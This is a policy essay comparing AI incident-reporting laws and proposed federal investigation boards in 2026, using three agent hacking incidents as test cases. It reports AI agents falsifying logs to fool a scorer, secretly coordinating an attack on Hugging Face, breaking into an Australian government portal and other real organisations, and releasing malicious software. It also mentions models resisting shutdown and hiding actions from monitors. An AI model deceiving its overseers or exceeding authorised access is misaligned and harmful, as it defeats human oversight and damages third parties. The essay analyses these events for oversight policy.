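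The public cannot request the reports under California's records law. From January 2027 the emergency office will publish an anonymised yearly summary, which will show how many incidents developers recognised but not how many they dismissed. Another department must review the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year. It does not have to review the definition of an incident, although the events of 2026 have tested that definition much more.

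### Shorter deadlines in New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. Developers will have to report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to Hochul's announcement, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer could gain time by taking longer to decide. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

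The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this was clear evidence of an increased risk of severe harm. A developer would still have had to judge the risk, but could not have dismissed an event merely because nobody was hurt or deceived.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A single death is enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophe sets the threshold at 50 casualties.

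A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the deadlines for first reports. A developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

The European Commission can do much more than California's emergency office if it disagrees with a developer. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It can therefore examine an event that the developer considers minor, if someone tells it about the event.

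### Three events of 2026

The Hugging Face attack shows how much room a developer has to argue that an incident doesn't count. No one died or was hurt, and nobody has suggested damage near $1 billion, so only California's fourth category could apply. Some agents had falsified their logs to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that a test's scorer is not one of its "controls or monitoring", and that all this happened during an evaluation. A critic could reply that the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, and that hundreds of agents secretly organising a real attack are good evidence of increased risk. I think the critic has the stronger argument, but under the law OpenAI decides first.

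The public cannot look up whether OpenAI filed a report with California. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

In Europe, the attack looks like the kind of cybersecurity breach that developers have five days to report under the code of practice. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI might argue that this applies because most of the agents used an unreleased model. But some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents arguably ended up operating in those conditions.

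The second event involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* mentions that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed a statistics portal used by the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. That would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline, and also California's 15-day deadline unless OpenAI learned of the intrusion on or after 26 August.

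Neither deadline would probably have applied, because there is no sign that the intrusion hurt anyone or came close to a catastrophe. Even if it had qualified, SB 53 would have required the developer to report it to an office in California. The law does not require developers to tell a computer's owner that their agents have broken into it, though data breach laws sometimes do.

Anthropic disclosed the third set of events on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. One model released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

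| Event | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, if it had been in force | EU rules | AI Kill Switch bill, if it had been law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Arguable, under the deception category | Probably the same answer as California | Probably reportable, unless the testing exemption applies | Probably not covered, because it began in a test |
| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Unclear. It depends on how serious the breach was | Depends on what the agents were doing at the time |
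| Anthropic's three breaches | Probably not reportable, unless a model deceived Anthropic | Probably the same answer as California | Possibly reportable as cybersecurity breaches | Probably not covered, because they began in evaluations |

A simpler trigger, an AI agent getting into a computer without the owner's permission, would have covered all three. An engineer can usually establish this from logs without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and the computer's owner can report it too. This trigger would bring in some trivial cases, so the office receiving the reports would need a quick way to screen them, like the one NRC inspectors use for minor deficiencies.

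### A kill switch with an exception for tests

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to be able to turn off their systems immediately, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". Henrys describes this as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend, in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*.

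Under the bill described in Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, a company would have 15 days to report incidents such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring systems, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. These thresholds are much lower than California's. The department could also check a company's account through audits, inspections and forensic reviews, and order it to preserve model weights and activity data. A company would have 48 hours to appeal against an order, which would stay in force in the meantime.

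Yet the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and most of the agents in the attack used a model that OpenAI had not released.

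Lieu and Moran had good reason to include some exception, because a laboratory that tests whether models resist shutdown will see it happen, and Homeland Security should not have to treat each case as an emergency. But their exception is broader than California's, which covers only tests designed to produce the behaviour in question. Congress could limit it to events that stay on computers whose owners have agreed to the test. The exception would then have stopped covering the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as soon as the models reached somebody else's servers.

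The bill would also have the Department of Homeland Security both investigate incidents and order shutdowns. If the department left a dangerous model running and an accident followed, it would have to decide whether its own inaction contributed. The Bureau of Air Commerce was in much the same position in 1935.

### Three proposed investigators

Two bills and one outside proposal would give the investigation to a new federal investigator. Democratic Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan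 Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, proposed a federal investigator in a September Guardian article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length.

| | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE board | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President nominates five members and the Senate confirms them | The bill has membership rules, but its sponsors have not publicised the details | Left open |
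| Host agency | None. The board would be independent | CISA | Left open |
| Trigger | Major cyber incidents, mainly in federal civilian systems and critical infrastructure | Major cyber incidents that meet published criteria, after a majority vote | "Clear triggers" that Congress would set |
| Subpoena power | Yes | None announced | Yes |
| Conflict rules | None announced | Yes | None specified |
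| Publication | Findings and recommendations | Selection criteria. Congress would oversee the work | A public account, as with the NTSB |
| Legal effect | No regulatory power | No regulatory or enforcement power, and no findings of liability | Fact-finding only |

Markey's board is closest to the NTSB. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would also study near misses and failures of government oversight, and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. Its subpoena power would let it ask the questions that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation. Its members would face the same risk of dismissal as the NTSB's, but they would only investigate and advise, which may give them a better claim to the small exception the Supreme Court left open.

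The main weakness is the trigger, which depends on whose computers the agents attack. Hugging Face is a private company and might not count as critical infrastructure, and the Medicare portal belongs to a foreign government. The board also might not have authority over a failure that stayed inside a developer, such as a model that misled its testers. Such failures could be the most useful incidents to study, because they may come before any attack on a hospital or power grid.

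The ROOT CAUSE board has a weaker position. CISA issues binding orders to federal agencies about fixing security flaws. If AI agents got into a federal network through a flaw that CISA had told agencies could wait, a board inside CISA would be judging CISA's own decision. Homeland Security also housed the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost all its members through a single memo in January 2025. Four Democratic senators asked the department to bring it back a few months later (Government Executive, *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board*, 2025). An Act of Congress would make the new board harder to abolish, but the department could still leave it understaffed.

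Published accounts of the ROOT CAUSE bill also differ on liability. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews, like the NTSB's, would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov reports that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. Developers could talk much more freely under the second version, but victims who need evidence would be much worse off.

Requiring a majority vote to open an investigation could also let members avoid embarrassing cases. Wheeler (2024), a security specialist, complained in testimony to a Senate committee in January 2024 that the Cyber Safety Review Board seemed to be choosing "only noncontroversial topics everyone already understands the fixes for". Published criteria would make it harder to avoid an embarrassing case, but members could still vote against investigating one that met them. In 2024 Torres called for something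 stricter, telling MeriTalk that there should be "an automatic process" for federal investigation after a cyber attack or accident.

Arnold and Llerena would avoid this problem by having Congress set the triggers in advance. They would also have each investigation "be bound to the incident". Developers would welcome that limit because it would stop an investigator from using one breach as an excuse to read everything. But OpenAI's agreement with METR was also limited to one incident, and it excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a pattern. Investigators should therefore be able to examine similar earlier events that might explain the one under review.

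At least one proposed board would be less independent. Under bill text from Sen. Warner's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, and the secretary, the head of CISA and other agency heads would choose its members. Agency heads could therefore help choose the people who assess the risks of an AI system their own agency had promoted or bought.

### Is a new board worth having?

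A sceptic could first object that there are too few known AI incidents to keep investigators busy. The NTSB handles well over a thousand aviation events a year, while the public knows of only a handful of serious break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Investigators with little to do lose their skills or look for work to justify their budget.

But the known cases are probably a small share of the total, since developers decide what to disclose. METR documented 44 incidents of deliberate misbehaviour for one report, and Arnold and Llerena mention that agents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all hacked outsiders. In quieter months the board could study near misses or recheck a sample of incidents developers had called minor. The board would not have to be expensive. With the Chemical Safety Board's budget of about $14 million, it could complete four investigations a year at $3.5 million each. By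 comparison, the Kill Switch bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

Finding the staff would be harder. In September, House Democrats, criticising their opponents, said that nearly 1,000 CISA employees, about a third of its workforce, had been fired, sidelined or pushed out since January 2025 (MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*). An agency that has shrunk that much will struggle to compete with AI companies for experts. A companion to the ROOT CAUSE bill would let CISA bring in specialists from universities, national laboratories and private companies. Arnold and Llerena suggest working with organisations such as METR.

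Both ideas would help, but they would bring in people who have worked for developers or hope to. The board would still need enough full-time staff of its own to decide which questions to ask.

Others think private organisations could do the work without a board. Writing about cyber incidents, DFRLab (2024), a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, argued that no private body has the position or the incentives to do this well, because firms that respond to incidents have to consider their customer relationships. The argument applies less directly to METR, which takes no fees from developers, but METR also worried about whether it would be invited back.

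Secrecy is a harder objection. An investigator may need to examine a model's weights, its unreleased training methods or a description of an unfixed flaw in a power grid. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This favours a public board, whose staff could get clearances and read material that METR could not.

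Developers would still worry about rivals seeing their secrets. The Washington Times (2024) reported similar unease over giving subpoena power to the Cyber Safety Review Board, some of whose members worked full-time in the private sector. Full-time public members would reduce this risk, and Arnold and Llerena propose protecting some confidential information by law. The public still could not check what stayed secret, but the board could at least mark where it left information out, as METR did.

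It is reasonable to object that a new board would duplicate existing inquiries, since several federal and state authorities are already asking OpenAI about related events. When Arnold and Llerena wrote that only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the incident, those authorities had not yet used their subpoena powers. They have since demanded evidence.

Arnold and Llerena want one agency to lead, with priority over the others. The NTSB already has priority over other federal agencies in most transport investigations. A similar rule for AI would stop two federal agencies from asking the same engineer the same questions, but it would not bind Congress and might not bind the states. It could also cause harm if the lead agency were the one friendliest to developers, because stricter agencies would have to wait. The law could make them wait for access to witnesses but still require the company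 to preserve evidence for all investigators.

Some lawmakers would rather rely on courts. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what an agent could do and failed to take reasonable precautions against it hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that penalties could be criminal as well as civil. In the threshold model, this liability would make a developer bear more of L, giving it more reason to fix a gap before anyone gets hurt.

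It would also make written warnings riskier for the company. If an agent attacked somebody in June, a candid report of a near miss in March would be good evidence that the developer already knew about the agent's abilities. Legally protecting the board's interviews, but not the developer's ordinary records, would reduce this problem.

### What Congress can do before the bills pass

Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December 2026. The Kill Switch bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted a vote before the session ended on 3 January. Any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

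Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That improves the chances of Markey's approach, but with those seats Democrats would be 31 votes short of overriding a presidential veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate, if every member voted. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, but he may find it easier to accept a board that can only investigate and advise than a department that can turn a model off.

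More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its leaders. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to assess the causes of any AI malfunction quickly through members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. This might produce a useful account within days, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to answer, and its industry contacts may work for the company involved.

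Congressional committees have subpoena power, as Gizmodo noted when House Democrats asked for AI executives to testify about the hacks, so they can get evidence from an unwilling developer without waiting for a new law. But committee members are politicians, usually without technical staff who could analyse a thousand transcripts, and the majority decides whom to call. On election night Markey joked that Democrats would need to "plant new forests" to print all their subpoenas. A developer facing that committee would have little reason to think it was impartial.
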